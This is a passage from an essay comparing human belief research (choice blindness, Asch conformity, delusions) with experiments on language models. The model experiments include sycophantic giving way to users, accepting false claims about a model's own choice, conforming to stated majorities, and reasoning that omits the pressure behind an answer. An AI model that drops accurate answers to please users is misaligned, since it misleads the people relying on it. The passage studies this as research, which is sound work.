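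Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two. The average missed reversal moved an opinion by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. On at least one issue, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that three raters who didn't know that view all agreed on which position they were defending. Participants who noticed a reversal said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

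*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the same kind of experiment, run just before the 2010 Swedish election with policies that divided the two main coalitions. While each of 113 people filled in a questionnaire, the experimenter secretly filled in another one favouring the other side, then stuck it over theirs. People corrected 22% of the reversed answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. When asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched sides and 19% had gone from a clear intention to being undecided. The study's figure of 48% open to changing sides also includes people who were undecided from the start. Intentions hardly changed in a comparison group whose answers the experimenters left alone.

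The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study in Buenos Aires a week before the 2015 presidential election. Their 56 participants missed 60% of the reversals they had to explain, but nobody who supported a candidate switched. In an online version with thousands of people, 5% of those who saw reversed answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. So people can lose track of what they said about policy and still know whom they support. Even in Sweden, about half of those whose vote didn't change cited their ideology or how they had voted before.

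### Whether the new opinion lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before telling people that some of their answers had been reversed. In the first experiment, 140 people rated 12 policies on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. People corrected 48% of the moved answers. They rated the same policies again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table gives the share of these later ratings that were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer.

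| Original answer | Minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Reversed, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Left alone | 11% | 12% |

The top row exaggerates the effect of the trick, because people probably accepted reversals more often on policies they had no firm view about, and those ratings would have changed anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the reversed answers, accepted or not, and the ones left alone, because the software chose at random which answers to reverse. About 43% of all reversed answers had changed sides minutes later (0.52 × 73% + 0.48 × 10%), and about 26% after a week. The trick still had an effect after a week, though much of it had worn off.

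Half of the participants had to give reasons for the answers they reviewed, and the other half only had to read the answers aloud. When participants accepted a reversed answer as their own, their later ratings shifted further if they had given reasons for it. They had made the arguments for the other side themselves, so they had no reason to distrust the source.

### No opinion, a weak one, or one out of reach

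These results would count against belief only if they showed that people had no opinion to begin with. They might instead show that the opinion was weak, or that people had one but couldn't tell what it was. Some participants may also have noticed the reversal but not mentioned it out of politeness.

Politeness can't explain much of this. The Lund researchers told people that they had no political agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's answers, and participants could easily have said that they ticked the wrong box. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that the interviews afterwards had ruled out a fear of speaking up. The online study from Argentina had no interviewer to offend, yet people left 55% of the reversed answers unchanged. That figure may be inflated because the software put each reversed mark just past the middle of the scale, where some people may have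 thought it close enough. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in reversed answers even when they didn't ask to change them, and suggest that people detect the reversal unconsciously. Part of the drop in confidence could come from the marks being near the middle, since people in Strandberg's study were generally less confident of moderate answers.

The answers that Strandberg's software didn't alter show that most people did have opinions. A person with no opinion who answers at random will change sides half the time. Only 12% of these answers had changed sides after a week, so at most 24% of them can have been random. The same limit should hold for the reversed answers. Since people accepted 52% of the reversals, at least 28 of every 52 accepted reversals must have replaced an opinion that would otherwise have stayed the same, while up to 24 may have involved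 no opinion at all. This assumes that people weren't remembering what they had marked the week before.

Hall and colleagues consider using choice blindness as a decisive test of opinions, under which an opinion that someone fails to defend was never real. They reject the test because it would mean that half the Swedish population has no views on the most prominent moral questions of the day, which they call "a most uninviting conclusion to draw". This is the parity argument, which they applied to survey research years before anyone applied it to chatbots.

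Weak opinions explain more of the missed reversals. In Strandberg's study, people were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confident, and detection also rose with strength of agreement in the moral survey and the Argentine study. But even when people had marked the end of the moral scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. In both the moral survey and the Swedish election study, people who rated themselves as generally certain of their views corrected no more answers than anyone else. In any case, a weak opinion is still an opinion, just as a credence of 0.6 is still a credence.

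In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In their best-known experiment, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When explaining their choices, nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences in quality that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by inferring a plausible cause.

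Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue that research. It also goes further, because the people with the photographs were wrong about which one they had picked, while the people with the stockings knew which pair they had picked and were wrong only about why. Researchers also had to compare many people to find the error in the stocking study, but with a swap they can show that a single person's reason can't be true.

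Choice blindness makes sense if people learn about their own opinions partly as an onlooker would. A woman looking at a questionnaire she has just filled in has excellent evidence of what she thinks, and no reason to suspect that someone has changed her answers. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study by Strandberg and others, proposes that people treat their survey answers as their own behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. Even the people who corrected an answer trusted the questionnaire and assumed they had misread it.

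### Ratings of chatbot replies

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran versions of the experiment on people and language models. The paper is a single-author preprint with 50 human participants, so the exact percentages need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair, as human raters do for fine-tuning. After some rounds, a new page showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For each person, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected. People raised no objection in 91% of these 200 cases.

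The reasons people gave suggest that far fewer than 91% had forgotten their choice. Wu sorted the reasons with the help of language models and checked the results by hand. About 21% of the reasons described the swapped reply, 34.5% described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". The people who described their original choice seem to have remembered what they picked but not read the new page closely. Nine others never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The participants were paid workers with 20 pairs to get through, so they had little reason to stop and complain.

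Wu also gave 200 pairs to each of fifteen models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model picked a reply and explained why. The next message said, for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. (Wu tested open pressure to reconsider separately.)

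In another condition, the models first answered with a letter and no explanation. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six kept rejecting it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the false statement against their earlier text rather than monitoring themselves.

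That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, but its 51.7% is the most extreme of the fifteen results. The model's letter was also still in the conversation and contradicted what the user said, so the model can't have accepted the statement for lack of information. It may have deferred to the user, or reread the two replies and found the other one just as good. Wu reports that models accepted the user's statement more often when their first preference was weak, which would fit the second explanation. But Wu counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human rating in the dataset, and a model can hold such a preference firmly.

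### Matching the two tests

It would be a mistake to set the people's 91% beside the models' 1.5%, because the two groups faced almost opposite problems.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the choice | Altered | Intact |
| The two replies | Only the rejected one on screen | Both still in the conversation |
| Source of the error | The page itself | A remark by the user |
| How to catch it | Remember | Reread |

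To give people the same test as the models, a researcher would leave both replies on the screen, with the person's tick and written reasons beside them, and have an interviewer say "So you preferred A" to someone who had ticked B. Nearly everyone would presumably object. In the version without explanations, the screen would show the replies and the tick but not the reasons.

The test used on people is harder to give to models. A researcher could change a model's earlier answer from B to A and ask it to explain the choice. A person shown a false record still has a memory that might contradict it, but a standard model keeps nothing of its original answer once the text has changed. The model could object only by judging the replies again and finding that it wouldn't have picked A.

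The moral survey is a better starting point, because the people in the park could reread each statement and ask themselves whether they agreed with it, without needing to remember where they had put a mark. A model could do the same. A researcher could first ask it about each of 12 statements in many fresh conversations, to find which answers it gives nearly every time. The researcher could then have it answer all 12 in one conversation, reverse two of the answers in the text, and ask it to go through them. If it corrected reversals mainly on the statements where its answers had been steady, it would resemble the people in Strandberg's study. The researcher would have to look for lasting effects later in the same conversation.

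### Mistakes about oneself

A man who believes that petrol taxes should rise and a man who believes that he said so have different beliefs, and the swap attacks the second one directly. When the man accepts a false record, he has made a mistake about himself. Whether he also had no view about petrol taxes depends on the rest of what he says and does, such as how he answers when nobody has tampered with the form. On that evidence, most of the people in these studies had views, many of them weak, and failed to recognise them. (Some philosophers deny that moral and political opinions are beliefs at all. Nobody seems to have tried the trick with "Paris is the capital of France", where one would expect people to catch it.)

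The two kinds of mistake aren't completely separate, because some people changed what they thought as a result of being wrong about what they had said. An opinion can't have been very firm if a false report of it was enough to reverse it. But people also change their minds after hearing a good argument, and we don't conclude that they had no opinion before.

Likewise, a model that accepts a false claim about what it chose may or may not have had a preference. If it picks B in 99 out of 100 fresh conversations and then agrees that it picked A, it has a steady preference but reports it wrongly. Rejecting the false claim isn't evidence of self-knowledge either if the original answer is still in the conversation, because a different model could read it and point out the same error. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour were no more accurate than outsiders'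 guesses. An equivalent test for models would remove every written clue and check whether a model can tell which answers are its own better than an outsider can.

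## Changing an answer under social pressure

People also change their answers when nobody has tampered with the record and other people simply disagree. Suppose a woman says that a shop shuts at six, three colleagues say it shuts at five, and she then says five. There are four things that could have happened:

- She took her colleagues' answers as evidence and now thinks five is more likely.
- She still thinks it shuts at six but doesn't want an argument.
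- The disagreement flustered her, and she no longer believes it shuts at six, though she learned nothing that should have changed her mind.
- She was guessing when she said six.

Unless she was guessing, she had a belief to begin with. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence. Under informational influence, she treats her colleagues' answers as evidence about the world. Under normative influence, she wants the group to accept her, or at least wants to avoid a public argument with it. Either kind could make her lose a belief without good reason, for example if she gives her colleagues' answers far more weight than they deserve.

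### Asch's lines

In the 1950s Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with a group secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a reference line, and the participant answered near the end. On some rounds all the others gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines without a group were wrong about 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 participants gave the group's wrong answer on 36.8% of those rounds. *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that about three quarters of them did so at least once, and criticizes textbooks for rarely emphasizing the independent answers.

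In Asch's 1951 report, the rate of conforming answers fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. If participants had only been counting votes, this ally would have cancelled out just one of the people against them. The size of the drop suggests that they found it hard to be the only one disagreeing, though the ally might also have reassured them that they had understood the task.

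Rod Bond and Peter Smith collected 44 close replications in 1996 and found an average conformity rate of 25%. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader ran the experiment with 210 people, mostly students, at the University of Bern. Participants gave the wrong answer on 33% of the rounds in which the group did, or 25% when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. Rewards may have the opposite effect when the right answer is hard to see. In a small 1996 study that Franzen and Mader describe, prizes for accuracy roughly halved conformity on easy questions but increased it on difficult ones. That makes sense if people follow others on easy questions to fit in and on difficult ones to be right.

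Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. When the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Because the two sets of participants were pushed in opposite directions, either set may have moved much less than that from the answers it would have given alone. Some participants may also have had no opinion about trade unions before they were asked.

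### Answers in writing

Asch also had some participants write their answers down while the rest of the group still spoke. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants gave wrong answers 43% of the time in public and 12.5% in private. Both sets of participants heard the same wrong answers from the group, so they had the same evidence and differed only in whether the group would hear their response. People get about 1% wrong without group pressure, so answering in private removed nearly three quarters of the group's effect (30.5 of 42 percentage points).

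This is good evidence that most of the speakers who went along with the group still believed what they had seen. If hearing the group had removed that belief, the people who wrote their answers should have lost it too. But a correct written answer shows only that the writer could still tell which line matched, perhaps by looking again. The woman at work cannot check the shop door, so if she privately wrote "six" after saying "five", that would be stronger evidence that her belief had lasted.

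The 11.5 points that remained in private are harder to interpret. Participants who followed the group in private may have taken its answers as evidence, or they may have lost confidence for no good reason. Sowden and colleagues point out that answering differently from everyone else could also make people feel like outsiders and resist the group, which would make the private figure too low. In their experiment, 21 women judged shades of grey alongside three confederates, and everyone answered sometimes aloud and sometimes by typing. The same women showed both *compliance* (agreeing only in public) and *acceptance* (agreeing in private too).

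### When giving way is reasonable

Suppose a man is 80% sure that the answer to a question with two options is A. A friend who is right about such questions 70% of the time says B. If the answer is A, there was a 30% chance that the friend would say B, and if it is B, there was a 70% chance. By Bayes' rule, the man's new credence in A should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

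His credence in A should drop to 0.63, so he should still say A. If a second, equally reliable friend independently says B, his credence should drop to about 0.42, and it becomes reasonable to switch. If the second friend is only repeating the first, it should stay at 0.63. With a single adviser, he should switch only if the adviser's reliability is higher than his own initial confidence in A.

By this rule, Asch's participants had a good reason to give way. People alone are right about the lines 99% of the time. A participant who is 99% sure should become about 50% sure when one equally reliable person disagrees, and should be almost certain of being wrong when six independent people disagree. But the others answered aloud, one after another, so they might have been copying each other. It would also be so strange for a whole group to misjudge an easy line that a participant could reasonably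 suspect a trick or a misunderstanding. The written answers suggest that most participants didn't treat the group as overwhelming evidence.

### How models weigh advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared language models with this kind of calculation. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, and asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Then they told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other latitude, and asked for a final answer. (The other model didn't exist.)

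In some trials the conversation still showed Gemma's first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". With the answer hidden, Gemma gave way far too easily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is reasonable | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never reasonable | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually deferred to an adviser who was right only half the time on questions with two options, which is no better than a coin flip, unless Gemma was at least 77% confident in its own answer. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example above, overreacting by that much would lower the man's confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and he would wrongly switch after hearing one friend. Supporting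 advice changed Gemma's confidence by only 1.10 times the correct amount.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer, compared with 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also made it more confident, even with no advice, although the answer gave it no new information. Gemma wasn't simply copying the text, because when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in a separate test about which of two numbers was even, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

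Gemma evidently used the adviser's stated accuracy, since advisers with higher stated accuracy moved it more. That looks like informational influence with the advice badly weighted. Gemma also seems to have had a belief at the start, because the more confident it was at first, the less likely it was to switch. It may have given up a belief it had good reason to keep, or it may have treated the researchers' mention of the other answer as a hint about what they wanted.

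### Pressure from nobody in particular

In most studies of conformity in language models, researchers tell the model that several other people or models chose a certain answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, point out that such prompts both mention others and repeat an answer. To separate the two, they asked six small models a question, showed them six lines stating the same wrong answer, and asked again. They counted how many correct answers became wrong.

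| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines asserting an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same words from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same words from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The wrong answer was no more persuasive when it was attributed to anonymous people than when it had no speaker. With no speaker, there was no group for the models to fit in with, so that can't have been what they were trying to do. They may still have been deferring to whoever wrote the prompt. A person who found "The answer is B" printed six times on a quiz sheet might reasonably take it for the answer key. Hu and Qu didn't test people, so it isn't clear how unusual the models are, but an effect that needs no speaker is different from the one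 Asch found, which depended heavily on having an audience.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 openly available models eight sets of questions and a version of Asch's task with lines drawn as rows of equals signs. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. When seven other participants gave the same wrong answer, the models followed them 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to explain their reasoning first.

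They also gave some models an ally, after assigning everyone to groups such as Blue and Green. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, the model followed it 16.7% of the time with no ally and 16.4% with an ally from that group. An ally from the other group raised the rate to 21.4%. Asch's participants had no group labels, so the comparison isn't exact, but neither kind of ally helped the models resist the majority anything like as much as one ally helped his participants.

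### What the newest models will give up

The models in those studies are small or old. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six of the strongest recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as "the ____ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". The researchers first asked each model 100 times to see which words it used on its own. GPT-6 Luna most often filled the gap in the rainforest sentence with "relentless".

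They then offered the model its favourite word, a rival and two fillers, again 100 times. In later trials they said that other participants had all chosen whichever of the two main words the model picked less often. With ten others, the average shift towards the group's word was:

| Rival to the model's favourite word | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used | 49 |
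| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| An unused word with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 |

For instance, a model that chose the rival in 30 of 100 trials when alone would choose it in 79 after a shift of 49 points. A single other participant produced a shift of 22 points towards words the model already used, and ten others had about the same effect as five. The models also varied a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points towards words it already used, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted by 73.

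Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link the words a model already used to informational influence and the unused ones to normative influence. That seems too simple, since a model could switch to an unused word because it fits the sentence. The models moved freely among words that fit the gap, but did not switch to words that changed the meaning. Similarly, a man who doesn't mind whether dinner is pasta or rice can change his answer to match everyone else's without giving up any belief. Asch's participants, by contrast, chose lines that were plainly too long or too short. The models might do the same on questions with a single right answer, which this experiment didn't include.

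### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or its own judgment. Fine-tuning probably encourages it, because human raters often prefer answers that agree with them. This pressure doesn't extend to agreeing with other participants in a conversation, so Soffer and colleagues treat conformity with them as a separate tendency.

Wu falsely told models that they had chosen a reply they had rejected, and also openly pressured them to change their choice. When applying open pressure, the user correctly stated which reply the model had preferred, said the other was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Most of the models had firmly rejected a false statement about their choice, so they could tell which reply they had picked but still abandoned it.

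Many of those choices were close. Wu's human participants agreed with the ratings already in the dataset only 56% of the time, and when a choice is that uncertain, the user's opinion might be a good enough reason to switch. But a model that switches nine times in ten is hardly responding to the details of each case. Wu didn't test people under the same pressure, and a paid assistant whose employer said "I think the other one is much better" might switch nearly as often. The experiment also tested only judgments about which reply was better, so it can't show how readily these models would change a correct answer to a plain factual question.

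### Kind or amount

Models give way at different rates in different studies. Soffer and colleagues found a rate of 13.3%, which is below the average for people in Asch's experiment, but Hu and Qu found a rate of 57.4% for answers from labelled people, which is far above it. Both studies tested three of the same models, so the difference must come largely from the questions and the way the researchers presented the others' answers. These figures don't show whether models in general conform more or less than people do.

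The causes seem to differ between people and models. People give way largely because of who is listening, and a single ally is enough to stop most of them from doing so. The smaller models respond mainly to an answer's presence in the text, whoever said it. But the difference isn't complete, because people also use others' answers as evidence and some models react to an audience. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana, after telling each model which one it privately preferred and that the others preferred the opposite. Four of the six went along with the others more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 didn't react to the named ballot alone, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review.

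For models, that is the closest equivalent to Asch's written answers, but the "private preference" was just a line in the prompt. A model could play a nervous employee without having any view about fruit. The experiment shows that an audience can affect what a model says, but not that the model still holds a different belief.

Asch's results are therefore a weaker defence of models than they first appear. We can excuse his participants because most people who answered in private got the lines right. A model that gives way to a user will usually answer correctly in a new conversation, which shows that the information is still in its weights. But starting a new conversation is like asking someone who never met the group, so it doesn't show what the model took to be true when it gave way.

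### Private answers for models

A better test would stay in the same conversation and rule out guessing by using facts that the model gets right in nearly every new conversation. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney until the model agrees. A second user then joins, says the first has left, and asks the model to book a flight for someone due to speak in the Australian parliament. If the model books a flight to Canberra, it probably agreed about Sydney only to please the first user. If it books one to Sydney, it may have changed its mind, or it may still be trying to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

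Varying the quality of the evidence would help to separate those. If the first user produced what looked like an official notice that parliament had moved, booking Sydney could be reasonable. If the user only asked "Are you sure?" three times, booking Sydney would be unreasonable, and the model would seem to have lost a belief for no good reason.

Researchers could also look for the private answer inside the model. They could train a probe on unrelated facts, check that it works on negated sentences and other topics, and then read the model's activations for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" before and after the user insists. A probe that still decoded the sentence as true while the model said "Sydney" would be the closest equivalent to a correct answer on Asch's slip of paper. Bito et al. compared how a named ballot and better-informed colleagues alter the activations of one Llama model.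 The two shifted activations in the earlier layers in different directions, but the analysis is preliminary and didn't look for a belief that survived the pressure.

The model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. If a model wrote "It's Canberra, but the user wants Sydney" before answering, that would be strong evidence of compliance. If it wrote nothing like that, we would learn little, because Hu and Qu found that models' explanations rarely mentioned the pressure that had changed their answers.

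People could take the flight test too. A researcher could have confederates talk someone into saying "Sydney", then have her book the speaker's ticket alone in another room.

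## Delusions and beliefs that do not guide action

Herrmann and Levinstein require that any belief-like state be put to use, as a belief is when someone acts on it by booking a flight. People can assert something with complete conviction and still not act on it. Some of the best-documented cases come from psychiatry.

People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions* (Miyazono and Bortolotti, 2014) mentions a man who said this about his wife but was never hostile to the "double" and treated her very gently. It also gives Shaun Gallagher's example of a patient who says the nurses are trying to poison him and then eats the food they bring.

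In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that people with Capgras delusion still recognise faces but lack the emotional response that familiar faces normally produce. Later measurements supported this, because these patients' skin responses were much the same for familiar and unfamiliar faces. The man's wife would look right to him but feel like a stranger, and he could explain that by believing she was an impostor.

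The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. But some delusions are true. Someone can have the delusion that their spouse is unfaithful and happen to be right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out.

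Many patients do act on their delusions. People who think they are being followed avoid places that seem dangerous. Some people with Cotard delusion, who say they are dead, stop eating and washing. Some people with Capgras delusion have attacked the supposed impostor, and a man who believed he had a second head was hospitalised after trying to shoot it. These are individual cases, so they show that delusions can guide action but not how often they do.

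### The argument that delusions are not beliefs

Miyazono and Bortolotti set out an argument that many philosophers accept, though they reject it themselves:

1. Many delusions don't do what beliefs do.
2. A state is a belief only if it does what beliefs do.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, fit with the person's other beliefs, guide action and produce suitable emotions. Resistance to evidence is part of the definition of a delusion. Some delusions also conflict with the person's other beliefs. One young woman with Cotard delusion said that she had died, perhaps of flu, while accepting that dead people can't move or talk. Another woman said that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, but in the same interview she also said that he was a patient in her hospital. The gentle husband and the man who eats the nurses' food also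 seem to lack the actions and emotions that their delusions would be expected to produce.

Gregory Currie argues that delusions are imaginings which the patient mistakes for beliefs. That would explain why they fit poorly with the patient's other beliefs, since what we imagine need not agree with what we believe. His view also requires people to be wrong about their own state of mind. The choice blindness experiments make that easier to accept, but those participants had a false record in front of them, so Currie needs another explanation for a mistake that can last for months. Andy Egan suggests that delusions have some features of belief and some of imagination, and calls them "bimaginations".

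Eric Schwitzgebel describes some delusions as in-between beliefs, in which a person has some of the dispositions typical of a belief but lacks others, so neither yes nor no fully answers whether they believe it. A man with Capgras delusion might tell everyone that his wife has gone and worry about where she is, but also flirt with the woman he calls an impostor. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all this, there is no further fact about whether the man really believes his wife has gone.

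This is different from being unsure. The man in the example is certain in conversation that his wife has gone but relaxed at dinner, and no single credence fits both. If his credence were 0.5, he would hedge when he talked about it and be wary at dinner. Schwitzgebel applies the idea to healthy people too, such as an absent-minded driver who learns that a bridge on his way to work is closed but still sets off towards it the next morning.

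The objection to Schwitzgebel is that we often explain and predict what patients do by treating their delusions as beliefs. This works well for someone who stays indoors to avoid imagined pursuers, but not for the man who says the nurses are poisoning his food and eats it anyway. Whether a delusion counts as a belief may depend on the delusion.

### Ordinary failures and blocked actions

Lisa Bortolotti's defence starts from ordinary beliefs. Healthy people ignore evidence against their favourite theories, hold beliefs that conflict, and don't consistently act on what they believe. If we still call those states beliefs, we can't deny that delusions are beliefs because they have the same faults. (Miyazono and Bortolotti also cite preference reversals as an example of conflicting beliefs. That is a poor example, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's student knew the odds perfectly well.)

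The other part of the defence is that acting on a belief also takes motivation. Believing that the nurses have poisoned the soup leads a man to refuse it only if he cares enough about staying alive and can keep that goal in mind. Schizophrenia often brings depression, dulled emotion and trouble holding on to goals, and it can leave people with little support from those around them. A patient could therefore believe his delusion and still not act on it. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie make the related point that dispositions in general can be present while something else stops them from showing. For example, a glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped.

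Low motivation is a good explanation for a man who does nothing, but a weaker one for the gentle husband, because being kind to a woman he called an impostor also takes motivation. Miyazono and Bortolotti's evidence about motivation also comes from schizophrenia, whereas they quote other researchers who think the mismatch between belief and action may be typical of delusions that follow brain injury.

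We could test whether a loss of motivation explains a patient's failure to act on his delusion by comparing the delusion with his ordinary beliefs. If it does, he should also fail to act on his belief that lunch is at one. If he is always on time for lunch and fails to act only on the delusion, the problem isn't a general lack of motivation.

Miyazono and Bortolotti also attack the second premise, that a state has to do what beliefs do in order to be one. A kidney that can't filter blood is still a kidney, because filtering blood is what kidneys evolved to do. A delusion might likewise be a belief that isn't working, as long as the mechanisms that normally produce and use beliefs also produce and use it. They think there is already fairly good evidence that the same mechanisms produce both, since many delusions seem to be attempts to explain strange experiences, as ordinary beliefs explain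 ordinary ones, but they leave the overall question to future research. Hofweber and colleagues, who asked whether a model's internal states aim at truth, also made belief depend on what a state is for.

Carolina Flores disputes the first premise. She argues that people can respond to evidence against their delusions, but that their motives and other factors interfere. If she is right, belief can still require the ability to respond to evidence, even if people don't always use that ability. Cohen used the same distinction, between competence and performance, to defend human reasoning.

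### Whether the defence shows too much

Bortolotti's appeal to ordinary beliefs applies the parity argument to delusions. It removes an objection to counting delusions as beliefs, but it gives no evidence that they are beliefs, just as the parity argument gives no evidence of belief in the case of the coin whose heads counts as "yes".

Suppose a woman daydreams about having won the lottery. Her daydream doesn't respond to evidence, conflicts with what she knows about her bank balance and doesn't lead her to spend anything. Ordinary beliefs sometimes have all three faults, but her daydream doesn't count as a belief because she will say she was daydreaming if anyone asks.

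The case for delusions as beliefs therefore depends on the positive evidence, and Miyazono and Bortolotti offer three kinds. Patients sincerely assert their delusions, say that they believe them when asked, and sometimes suffer serious consequences for acting on them. The first two kinds of evidence are weaker if Currie is right that patients mistake imagining for believing. The third is hard for him to explain, because people don't usually use a knife or a gun against something they are only imagining.

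As with coherence, a critic can also weaken the requirement and ask only that a belief guide action reasonably often. This standard allows for an ordinary person's lapses but still excludes a delusion that hardly affects what the patient does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that delusions have the same faults as other irrational beliefs but can have them to a greater degree, and it mentions the worry that "belief" will stop being a useful notion if the criteria become too loose.

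Excuses for inaction need limits, just as appeals to separate compartments do, or no behaviour would ever count against a belief. Bayne and Pacherie's version needs a rule for which blocks are acceptable. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* argues that the rule would have to come from our everyday expectations of believers, and that by those expectations patients don't believe their delusions. That seems right about the man who eats the food, but I would expect most people to say that someone who barricades his door believes he has enemies. (In *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, Clutton avoids the problem by linking belief to conscious experience instead of behaviour, but then behavioural tests can't settle who believes what.)

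### Hesitating on a glass walkway

Tamar Gendler's best-known example of a belief that doesn't control behaviour involves healthy people on a glass walkway that extends over the edge of the Grand Canyon. Visitors know it will hold them, or they wouldn't walk out on it, but many hesitate and tremble when they look down.

In 2008 Gendler proposed that these visitors believe the walkway is safe but have an *alief* that it isn't. An alief is an automatic reaction that combines an impression (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and an urge (to step back). Evidence can change the visitors' beliefs without changing their aliefs. Gendler also cited an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people put a cyanide label on a bottle they knew contained sugar and were then reluctant to eat it.

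In this case, we have good independent evidence that fear is blocking the action. The visitor's fear depends on what she can see, so it should ease if someone covers the glass with a carpet, even though a carpet wouldn't make the walkway any stronger. She also acted on her belief that the walkway is safe when she paid for a ticket and stepped onto the glass. Her hesitation is therefore weak evidence that she lacks the belief, and it gives us reason to look for something that competes with it.

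### Models that bet against their own forecasts

People can fail to act on a stated belief even when fear doesn't explain it. In a 2008 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, people played a series of games with three options each and said what they expected their opponents to do. They chose the best response to those expectations in only about half of the games.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting website Metaculus and asked seven models how likely each event was. They then showed each model the market's probability, gave it 100 imaginary dollars and told it to bet in line with its own estimate.

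Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability and the market price implies 50%. A ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 50 cents but is worth 60 cents by the model's estimate, so the model should bet on "yes". How much it should bet depends on which goal Pal and colleagues set. If the goal is to make the most money on average, the model should bet all of its 100 dollars. Under their other goal, which penalises large losses more heavily, it should bet (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) of its money, or 20 dollars.

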